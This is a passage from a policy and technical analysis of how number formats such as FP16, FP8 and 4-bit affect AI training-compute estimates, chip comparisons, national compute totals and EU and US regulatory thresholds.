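The last step would have cast doubt on the mismatched DeepSeek-V3 estimate. That estimate, 7.9 × 10^24 operations, implies that each chip averaged 792 trillion operations per second, or 80% of its 16-bit peak. In NVIDIA's own FP8 tests, the newer B200 reached only 69% of its 16-bit peak.

### Facts for a developer to disclose

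Erben and colleagues give two lists of information that developers should have ready. The list for notifying the Commission before training includes the number format. The list of records to keep for verification asks for utilisation rates and chip allocations but does not mention formats explicitly. To let someone else reproduce a hardware estimate, a developer would have to disclose:

- the type and number of chips, and the chip-hours for each stage
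- the share of operations, or of time, in each format
- the average utilisation, with the peak used to calculate it and whether that peak is dense or sparse
- whether a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, and whether the figure includes recomputed results

Averages would be enough. Erben and colleagues point out that in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so separate records for every chip would be impractical.

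Readers could check an estimate with the architecture formula if they knew the numbers of active parameters and training tokens, but many developers consider these trade secrets. A developer could instead publish the chip-hours and the average number of operations per second that each chip achieved. For DeepSeek-V3, these would be 2.788 million chip-hours and 327 trillion operations per second. Multiplying the two figures by each other and by 3,600 seconds per hour gives the total training compute, so readers don't need to know the chip's peak performance, its utilisation or the number format.

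## Comparing chips across generations and adding up compute

A developer can report the speed its chips achieved, but nobody has such figures for a newly released chip or for all the chips in a country. People therefore use theoretical peaks to compare hardware, and their choice of number format affects both the progress they measure and the totals they reach.

### From the A100 to the B200

NVIDIA's A100 has a dense 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second. The B200, which came out about four years later, has a sparse 4-bit peak of about 18,000 trillion, or 58 times as much. Three changes multiply together to give that figure:

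| Change | From | To | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chip, same format (dense 16-bit) | 312 | 2,250 | 7.2 |
| Shorter numbers (16-bit to 4-bit) | 2,250 | 9,000 | 4 |
| Counting skipped zeros | 9,000 | 18,000 | 2 |

A program that uses dense 16-bit arithmetic on both chips can speed up by at most the first factor, 7.2. TPP, which multiplies speed by bit length and excludes sparsity, also rises 7.2-fold. Peak 8-bit speed does too, from 624 trillion integer operations per second on the A100 to 4,500 trillion operations per second on the B200. Part of the factor of 4 therefore comes from comparing the new chip's shortest format with a longer one on the old chip.

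Even a 7.2-fold gain overstates the progress in circuit design, because each B200 has two dies and each A100 has one. The gain per die is 3.6-fold. Epoch AI estimates that, after adjusting for inflation, the GB200 version of the B200 offered only about 2.7 times as much TPP per dollar in late 2025 as the A100 did in late 2023.

A developer who moved from 16-bit training on A100s to 4-bit training on B200s would gain more than 7.2-fold. NVIDIA measured a 1.59-fold speed-up from 4-bit training on the B200. If both chips reached similar utilisation in 16 bits, the total gain would be about 11.5-fold, a fifth of the headline figure.

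The next table compares newer chips and other makers' chips with the A100. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an online reference page, gives the speeds for AMD's MI300X. The speed for Google's TPUv7 is based on Epoch AI's estimate that the chip performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. *DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's Ascend 950*, a post on a developers' site, gives the rounded Huawei figures, which we assume are dense peaks.

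| Chip | Fastest dense peak, trillion operations per second | Multiple of the A100's 16-bit peak | TPP | Multiple of the A100's TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 6.3 | 15,832 | 3.2 |
| B200 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 29 | 36,000 | 7.2 |
| B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 43 | 54,000 | 10.8 |
| Rubin | 35,000 (4-bit) | 112 | 140,000 | 28 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,615 (8-bit) | 8.4 | 20,920 | 4.2 |
| Google TPUv7 | about 4,600 (8-bit) | 15 | about 37,000 | 7.4 |
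| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2,000 (4-bit) | 6.4 | 8,000 | 1.6 |

If you count every operation equally and take each chip's fastest format, the Ascend 950 matches the H100. But its TPP is half the H100's, because it needs 4-bit numbers to reach that speed. For a developer who trains in 8 bits, TPP gives the right ratio between these two chips.

TPP is less reliable for the B300, whose lead over the B200 comes from its extra 4-bit speed. Sparse peaks mislead in the opposite direction by hiding that lead, since both chips reach about 18,000 trillion sparse 4-bit operations per second.

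### H100-equivalents

Analysts often express a mixed stock of chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides each chip's dense 8-bit peak, floating-point or integer, by the H100's, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. For two types of chip, with N1 and N2 units and peaks of R1 and R2 trillion operations per second, the total is:

H100-equivalents = N1 × R1/1,979 + N2 × R2/1,979

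Epoch AI compares chips by their peak 8-bit performance, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. It uses 8-bit peaks because it believes 8-bit formats are now widespread in inference and training at major AI labs. It says another format, or total processing performance (TPP), would usually give the same ratios, since most chips run twice as fast when the bit length halves.

The table shows how many H100s one chip of each type is equivalent to. It assumes that the B300 is as fast as the B200 at 16 and 8 bits. The TPUv4i is an older Google chip that runs no faster in INT8 than in BF16.

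| Chip | By 16-bit peak | By 8-bit peak | By TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv4i | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| MI300X | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

Epoch AI is right about the three chips in the middle, but using 8-bit peaks halves the count for the TPUv4i, and using TPP raises it by half for the B300. The exact product has a smaller effect. Epoch AI notes that the B200 and B300 are rated about 10% higher per chip when NVIDIA sells them in its GB200 and GB300 systems.

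Epoch AI defines the unit differently in its database of computer clusters, dividing a cluster's highest peak at 32, 16 or 8 bits by the H100's 8-bit peak. Its documentation includes the example of a machine with 37,632 AMD MI250X chips, whose highest peak is 1.44 × 10^19 operations per second. This is also its 16-bit peak, since the chips run no faster at 8 bits. The machine counts as about 7,300 H100-equivalents under this definition, but would count as 14,600 if both chips' 16-bit peaks were used. Epoch AI warns that the unit "isn't a well defined measurement".

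The A100 lacks FP8, so Epoch AI uses its INT8 speed instead, which makes it count as 0.32 of an H100. But large developers train in floating-point formats. If they trained a model in FP8 on H100s and had to use 16 bits on A100s, each A100 would count as only 0.16 of an H100 at peak speed. A million A100s could therefore count as either 315,000 or 158,000 H100-equivalents.

The same question affects estimates for China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. By most accounts these chips lack FP8 support. If their INT8 speed is twice their 16-bit speed, the site matches about 81,000 H100s training in 16-bit, but only about 40,000 H100s training in FP8.

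### Growth rates in different databases

To measure a trend, an analyst has to keep the number format fixed or explain each change. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used dense 16-bit peaks for their main trend, based on a dataset they compiled of about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. They found that the speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing about 1.6-fold a year.

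The rule for including systems in the dataset was looser. A system qualified if its highest peak speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits was at least 1% of the leading system's. This favours newer chips with fast 8-bit arithmetic, but it affects only which systems enter the dataset, not the speeds in the main trend.

The leading systems in Pilz and colleagues' data show how much a change of format could add to measured growth. Summit, a US government machine, led in 2019 with 27,648 V100 chips, and xAI's Colossus led in March 2025 with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus's 16-bit peak is about 57 times Summit's. (Their footnote gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second, but its chips' peaks add up to 3.5 × 10^18, which also fits their statement that Colossus was over 50 times as fast.) Using the 8-bit peak for Colossus but the 16-bit peak for Summit would raise the ratio to 114. Spread over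 six years, that extra doubling would turn growth of 2.5-fold a year into about 2.8-fold.

Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit figures partway through a series distorts the trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is roughly ten times as fast as FP32, so the switch would add a roughly tenfold jump to the series.

| Quantity | Format | Growth per year |
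|---|---|---|
| Speed of a typical AI chip | FP32 | 1.28-fold |
| Speed of a typical AI chip | FP16 | 1.38-fold |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 16-bit, dense | 2.5-fold |
| Capacity of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 8-bit, dense | 2.5-fold |
| Performance per dollar of chips sold, 2023–2025 | TPP | 1.49-fold |

The first three rates come from Pilz and colleagues, who cite earlier work for the first two. The fourth is from Epoch AI, which found growth of roughly sixfold in 2023. The two rates of 2.5 match by coincidence, since one is for the largest machines and the other is for worldwide sales.

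For the last rate, Epoch AI used TPP instead of its usual 8-bit peaks. The choice matters because buyers had come to spend more on the GB300 than on any other chip. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 had 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 1.76 times for the GB200. The GB300 costs more than the GB200, so its lead comes from its 4-bit speed. If the two chips are equally fast at 8 bits, an 8-bit comparison would lower the GB300's figure to about 1.55 and make the GB200 the better buy.

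That one change would lower the average for all chips sold in the quarter by about 18%. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar would then have grown by about 30% a year instead of 40%. (Epoch AI's 49% comes from a trend fitted to all 12 quarters, so it is not directly comparable with either figure.)

Counting operations in any number format leaves out other limits on inference, such as memory and communication between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that covers these as well as compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents, as measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

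### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power", meaning capacity for AI work. The 2025 figures are from reports from the Digital China Summit (2025), Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) and CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The 2026 figures are from China News Service (2026), the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) and WAM's *China’s digital industry revenue rises 14.8%* (2026). One exaflop/s is 10^18 operations per second.

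| End of | Total, exaflop/s | Format in the report |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | None |
| June 2025 | 788 | None |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | None in English, FP16 in Chinese |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | FP16 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | FP16 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | None |

CCPIT's English report doesn't give the number format for the December 2025 total, but *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) gives the same total and specifies FP16. The June 2025 figure is probably FP16 too, because the National Bureau of Statistics reports growth of 177% in the year to June 2026, which matches the increase from 788 to 2,185.

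A total labeled FP16 may use either dense or sparse peaks. The total for December 2025 equals 1.6 million H100s at the dense peak, or 0.8 million at the sparse one. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China. That is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, close to the dense reading, though the dates and the chips covered may differ.

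### American and corporate totals

The United States has no official total to compare with China's because private companies own most of the hardware and measure it in different ways, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. That share of 15 million H100-equivalents is 10.8 million, or about 10,700 exaflop/s at the dense 16-bit peak. This can reasonably be compared with China's 1,590 exaflop/s if the Chinese total also uses dense peaks. Pilz and colleagues found a similar US share, 75%, and a Chinese share of 15%, in a sample that covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

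Corporate figures in the same unit are easier to compare. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. At dense 16-bit speeds, 2 million H100s provide about 1,980 exaflop/s. If the TPUs' 8-bit speeds are twice their 16-bit speeds, that quarter's shipments equalled about three-quarters of China's official total for September 2026.

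China's total should not be compared with the TOP500's 64-bit ranking. The Star reported in April 2026 that China's 1,882 exaflop/s was more than 6,000 times the country's capacity on that list. Two months later LineShine, a machine with no low-precision accelerators, joined the list at 2.198 exaflop/s. That addition brought the ratio below 1,000, even though China's AI capacity had barely changed.

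The Star also converts the 1,882 exaflop/s to the TOP500's 64-bit standard and gets roughly 120 to 230 exaflop/s, but doesn't explain how. If all of China's chips were H100s, whose 64-bit peak is about a fifteenth of their 16-bit peak, the result would be about 127. Dividing by four, because 64-bit numbers are four times as long as 16-bit ones, would give 470. Even 127 may be too high, because many AI chips have much less 64-bit hardware than the H100 and machines run the TOP500's test below their theoretical peak.

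A target and a reported total can also use different formats. According to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), China aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaflop/s in 2025, measured in FP32. At the end of that year, it reported 1,590 exaflop/s of AI compute in FP16, about five times the target figure but in a different format. Halving the total to convert it to FP32 gives 795 exaflop/s, still well above the target, but using the H100's ratio of ordinary FP32 speed to 16-bit speed gives only about 108. The target also covers general-purpose computers, so the AI total alone cannot show whether China met it.

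Some local figures are published without a number format. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has more than 125,000 "P" of computing power, 96% of it for AI. P stands for petaflop/s, a thousandth of an exaflop/s. Huawei's data centre in the city would have about 80,000 P at 16 bits. At 8 bits it would have about 160,000 P, which is more than the figure reported for the whole city.

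### When to use 4-bit peaks

A chip's peak 4-bit performance is a fair measure of its training capacity only if developers do most of their training in 4 bits. Epoch AI found that FP16 and BF16 each gained early users within two years, were used in half of newly trained models by about the third year and became the default within five. Based on that pattern, it expected in May 2025 that FP8 would become standard by around 2028 and that 4-bit training might follow.

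The estimate of when 4-bit training will become standard depends on the starting date. NVIDIA began shipping the H100, which has FP8 hardware, in late 2022, but in 2025 Epoch AI still described FP8 training as emerging. NVIDIA began shipping the first hardware for 4-bit training in late 2024. If 4-bit training takes as long as FP8 training to become standard after its first hardware ships, it would do so in about 2030. If we count instead from NVIDIA's first large 4-bit training runs in 2025 and 2026, half of new models would use 4-bit training by 2028 or 2029, and it would become the default in 2030 or 2031.

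A new format's share of compute could rise sooner than its share of models, because Epoch AI found that early users tend to train unusually large models. But this evidence covers only two completed adoption cycles, and 4-bit training loses more quality than the move to 16 bits did. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, saw no evidence in late 2025 that developers were using Blackwell's low-precision features at scale (*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*). NVIDIA has since trained Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra mostly in 4 bits, but it designs the chips, so it has more reason than most developers to try 4-bit training.

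Even when half of all training operations use 4 bits, the 4-bit peak will be too generous. If the other half use 8 bits, a B200's highest possible speed is:

1 / (0.5/9,000 + 0.5/4,500) = 6,000 trillion operations per second

The 4-bit peak would overstate this training capacity by 50%, and the 8-bit peak would understate it by 25%. The two errors are equal in size when about two-thirds of the operations use 4 bits. Until developers reach that point, probably around 2029 or 2030, the dense 8-bit peak is the better measure.

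## What a discount would do to legal thresholds

The choice of counting rule can decide whether a developer has any special legal duties, whereas an analyst who compares chips in an unsuitable number format only gets a ranking or growth rate somewhat wrong. The legal threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in US state laws such as California's SB 53. Neither the European Commission nor SB 53 weights operations by number format.

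### One training run under each rule

A hypothetical training run uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations, all in FP8. Its learning-based discount is 0.95, which is within the range of published estimates for 8-bit training.

| Rule | Count | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Learning-based discount of 0.95 | 1.14 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
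| Bit-length weighting, with 16 bits as 1 | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Only operations at 16 bits or above | 0 | No | No |

Any weight below 0.83 would put this run under the US threshold. The lowest published estimate of what 8-bit operations contribute is also about 0.83, which would put the run almost exactly at the threshold.

With the mixture of formats in *Puro-2B*, weighting by bit length would give 7.7 × 10^25, and counting only the 16-bit operations would give 3.4 × 10^25. Both totals are between the two thresholds.

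A law that weighted operations by bit length would also have to specify which bit length counts as one operation. The FP8 run counts as 6 × 10^25 operations if the unit is a 16-bit operation, but as 3 × 10^25 if the unit is a 32-bit operation. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by multiplying the number of operations by their bit length, as Total Processing Performance does. A threshold of 10^26 16-bit operations would then become 1.6 × 10^27.

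A weight below 1 exempts every run whose unweighted count falls between the threshold and the threshold divided by the weight. If 8-bit operations are weighted at 0.5, in proportion to their bit length, a threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt 8-bit runs between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grew four- to five-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, the largest runs double in size every five or six months, so a weight of 0.5 would delay their crossing a threshold by about that long. A weight of 0.25 for 4-bit runs would delay it by ten months to a year, and a weight of 0.95 by less than two weeks.

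### The same budget buys more operations

NVIDIA's B200 chips trained 1.59 times as fast in 4 bits as in 16, so the same number of operations took 63% of the time. If a threshold counts 4-bit and 16-bit operations equally, a developer who switched to 4 bits would reach it at about 63% of the former cost. Erben and colleagues put the training cost of 10^25 operations at roughly $7 million. If that figure is for 16-bit training, the switch would reduce it to about $4.4 million.

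Switching from BF16 to NVFP4 improves the model by less than the rise in operation count would suggest. A budget that buys 10^25 operations in BF16 buys 1.59 × 10^25 in NVFP4, or 59% more. NVIDIA's comparisons imply that a 4-bit operation is worth roughly 0.63 to 0.78 of a 16-bit one, so the NVFP4 run is worth about 1.0 to 1.24 × 10^25 16-bit operations, a gain of about 0 to 24%.

For each rule, the table compares a run that just reaches the threshold with a 16-bit run that just reaches it. It assumes that an 8-bit operation is worth 0.95 of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation 0.70, and uses NVIDIA's measured speed-ups of 1.32 for 8-bit and 1.59 for 4-bit.

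| Format and rule | Operations performed | Cost | Equivalent 16-bit compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, equal counting | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 8-bit, bit-length weighting | 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 8-bit, learning-based discount | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 4-bit, equal counting | 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 4-bit, bit-length weighting | 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 4-bit, learning-based discount | 1.43 | 0.90 | 1 |

Equal counting applies the law somewhat early, to models weaker than a 16-bit model at the same count. Bit-length weighting makes a much larger error by applying it late. A developer training in 4 bits could then spend 2.5 times as much as before, and use the equivalent of 2.8 times as much 16-bit compute, before reaching the threshold.

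### The case for a discount

Heim gives several reasons for using compute thresholds, and low-precision training weakens two of them. One is that more compute tends to produce a more capable model. If 4-bit operations contribute less, a 4-bit run and a 16-bit run with the same operation count do not produce equally capable models, and a discount would correct for the difference. Another is that compute tracks cost, so the law applies to wealthy developers and not to small ones. As operations get cheaper, developers with less money can reach the threshold.

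The EU AI Act gives the cost argument some support. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary in light of developments such as "increased hardware efficiency", and recital 111 says much the same. Faster low-precision arithmetic is an obvious example. But both passages are about adjusting the threshold, and neither mentions giving some operations less weight than others.

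A lawmaker worried about cost also has no clear reason to single out number formats. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that compute gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year. The whole gain from 4-bit training equals about a year and a half of that trend, and a discount for short formats would not correct for the rest.

A threshold set in money would address cost directly. Erben and colleagues find this feasible but harder to apply, because developers would have to agree on which staff and experiments to include, and regulators would have to keep adjusting for falling prices. Such a threshold would also in effect discount operations by training time, so a 4-bit run would count for 63% of a 16-bit run with the same number of operations.

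Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, complains that current policies don't specify how to handle quantisation, the use of fewer bits per number. Erben and colleagues also reply that hardware-based estimates stay consistent whatever precision the developer chooses. That is true only if the peak throughput and utilisation figures are for the same precision. Even then, the estimates give only the number of operations, which doesn't settle whether low-precision operations should count for less.

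### The case against a discount

For 8-bit training, the discount is too small to matter in law. The Commission already accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a 5% discount would fall within that margin. Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the training compute.

Thresholds also ignore much larger differences between models with the same count. Heim estimates that changes made after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. It would be odd for a regulator to correct for a 5% loss from rounding but ignore a fivefold gain. The case for a discount is stronger for 4-bit training, where the loss could be 30% or more, but that is still much smaller than the gains after training.

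Heim argues that cheaper hardware does not justify a higher threshold, and calls the Act's mention of hardware efficiency "somewhat misplaced". More efficient hardware lowers the price of compute, but a model trained with 10^25 operations is just as capable when those operations cost less. If the law exists to find capable models, lower costs are a reason to keep them covered, because more developers can afford to build one.

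This argument is persuasive for a regulator concerned with what a model can do, but less so for one trying to protect small companies from paperwork, and the Act serves both purposes. Heim also accepts that society may get better at managing a given level of capability, in which case a threshold could reasonably rise, but it would rise for 16-bit and 4-bit models alike.

A learning-based discount would have the same problems as "effective compute", a measure that adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. Heim advises regulators against using effective compute for now. They would have to choose a way to measure performance, and a technical measure such as loss may not reflect what a model can do in practice. They would often have to wait until training had finished, although the law is meant to give early warning. Publishing the figure could also reveal a company's technical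 progress to its competitors, and publishing a discount based on a developer's own rounding method would reveal such progress.

Weights would also make early warning harder because the weighted total could change if a developer switched number formats during training. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, keep monitoring it, and notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that they will cross the threshold. Suppose a developer plans 1.9 × 10^25 operations in FP8. With bit-length weighting, the planned total is 9.5 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 threshold. If training became unstable and engineers moved a tenth of the operations to BF16 to fix it, the total would rise to 1.045 × 10^25. The developer would then have to notify the AI Office, even though the change would improve the model only slightly, if at all.

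### Changing legal status by changing format

Under equal counting, a developer cannot get a planned run below a threshold by changing its format. The developer has to perform fewer operations, which means training a smaller model or using less data. Heim counts this among the main advantages of compute thresholds. Developers already try hard to save compute, so cutting it further to avoid regulation would usually make their models less capable.

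Equal counting creates a weak incentive to use longer formats. A developer that wanted the best possible model just below the threshold would train in 16 bits, because each operation would contribute more to the model. On the assumptions in the table, it would pay 59% more than for a 4-bit run and get the equivalent of 43% more compute. Few developers are likely to plan a model around this.

Bit-length weighting would reward the opposite choice, switching from BF16 to FP8, much more. The switch would halve the count and reduce training time by about a quarter, though the model would be slightly worse. The developer would save money and could also fall outside the scope of the law. Most of the remaining difficulty is in engineering, since low-precision runs are more likely to become unstable and need more careful methods. Developers who already do that work to train faster would get the legal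 benefit with no extra effort.

Counting only high-precision operations would reward a switch to lower precision even more than a discount would, because work moved to 8 bits would not count at all. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of training compute can encourage designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. Both rules would create that incentive, while counting operations equally at every precision would mostly avoid it.

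An accurate learning-based discount would remove the incentive. If a 4-bit operation is worth 0.70 of a 16-bit one, a developer needs 1.43 times as many to match a 16-bit model, so the discounted total equals that of the 16-bit model. But a law would have to set a figure, and the correct one differs between methods. If the law set 0.70 and a developer's method achieved 0.85, the developer could stay below the threshold while using the equivalent of 1.2 times that much 16-bit compute. As methods improved, the figure would become too low, and more capable models would fall below the threshold.

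The Commission can designate models below the threshold, which limits what a developer could gain from a favourable counting rule. But it must decide on each model individually, while the threshold applies automatically.

### Contesting a single classification

The EU already has a procedure for a model whose operation count overstates its capability. When a developer notifies the European Commission, it may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission says the developer should support this argument with actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises it to describe the model's design, data and training techniques.

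A developer could use this procedure if 4-bit training had left its model clearly weaker than others with the same operation count. The Commission would then judge the evidence for that model, without anyone having to agree on a general weight for 4-bit operations.

The developer would have to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced current models, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed them. Showing that rounding had caused some loss would not be enough. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the count exceeds the threshold, so a developer would have a much better chance with a 4-bit model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations than with one trained with 10^26.

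Developers must comply with the rules while the Commission considers their arguments, so the procedure offers no immediate relief. It could also become slow if many developers used it. But it tests how capable the finished model is, which a learning-based discount only estimates.

### Moving the threshold instead

If nearly all large runs used the same format, a discount would have the same effect as a higher threshold. Counting each 8-bit operation as half with a threshold of 10^25 would exempt the same 8-bit runs as counting each in full with a threshold of 2 × 10^25. Raising the threshold requires no records of formats. A discount differs in effect from a higher threshold only while developers use different formats, and it then favours those with the newest hardware.

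The two methods also require different legal steps. The Act lets the Commission change the thresholds by delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the whole text. The rule that all operations count equally is in the Commission's guidelines, which it can revise more easily. But the Act states the threshold as an amount of computation measured in floating-point operations, and a weighted total is arguably a different quantity. A discount introduced through guidelines alone might therefore not survive a court challenge.

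Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 because they expect 10^25 to cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 had confidence intervals ranging from 25 to 2,007. Even a discount for 4-bit training would be small compared with that uncertainty.

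They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known run. If every developer used the same format, a discount would not change which models this threshold covered, because it would reduce every run's count and the threshold by the same proportion.

A discount could have a perverse effect when developers use different formats. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, which used 5 × 10^26 operations in FP8. The threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a BF16 run of 3 × 10^25 would be below it. Weighting operations by bit length would halve the count for the largest run and lower the threshold to 2.5 × 10^25. The BF16 run would then be above the threshold, so a smaller developer using older chips would become subject to the law because the leading developer had received a discount.

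A fixed threshold still needs regular review. Erben and colleagues argue for lowering it as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but they also give limited staff and society's adaptation to AI as reasons to raise it. They suggest reviews twice a year. Regulators could account for losses from low precision in the same reviews and combine all the adjustments into a single revised figure. If 4-bit training became standard and each operation was worth 0.70, the equivalent of a 10^25 threshold would be about 1.4 × 10^25.

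### Proposals to raise the EU threshold

Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the French government had asked the Commission to update the threshold before the rules took effect in August 2025. In July 2025, independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models also called for a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025).

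MLex, a regulatory news service, also reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update at a European AI Board meeting on 18 September, and preferred to keep the update separate from the EU's wider effort to simplify its digital rules.

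In early 2026, the review was still among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which is based on an internal note. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that the criteria for designating models as posing systemic risk had lower priority in the same note. His *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although dozens of models could soon cross it.

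The counting rule would still matter if the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 operations, matching the US state laws. The FP8 run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would be just above the threshold in both places if all operations counted equally, but weighting them by bit length would exempt it from both.
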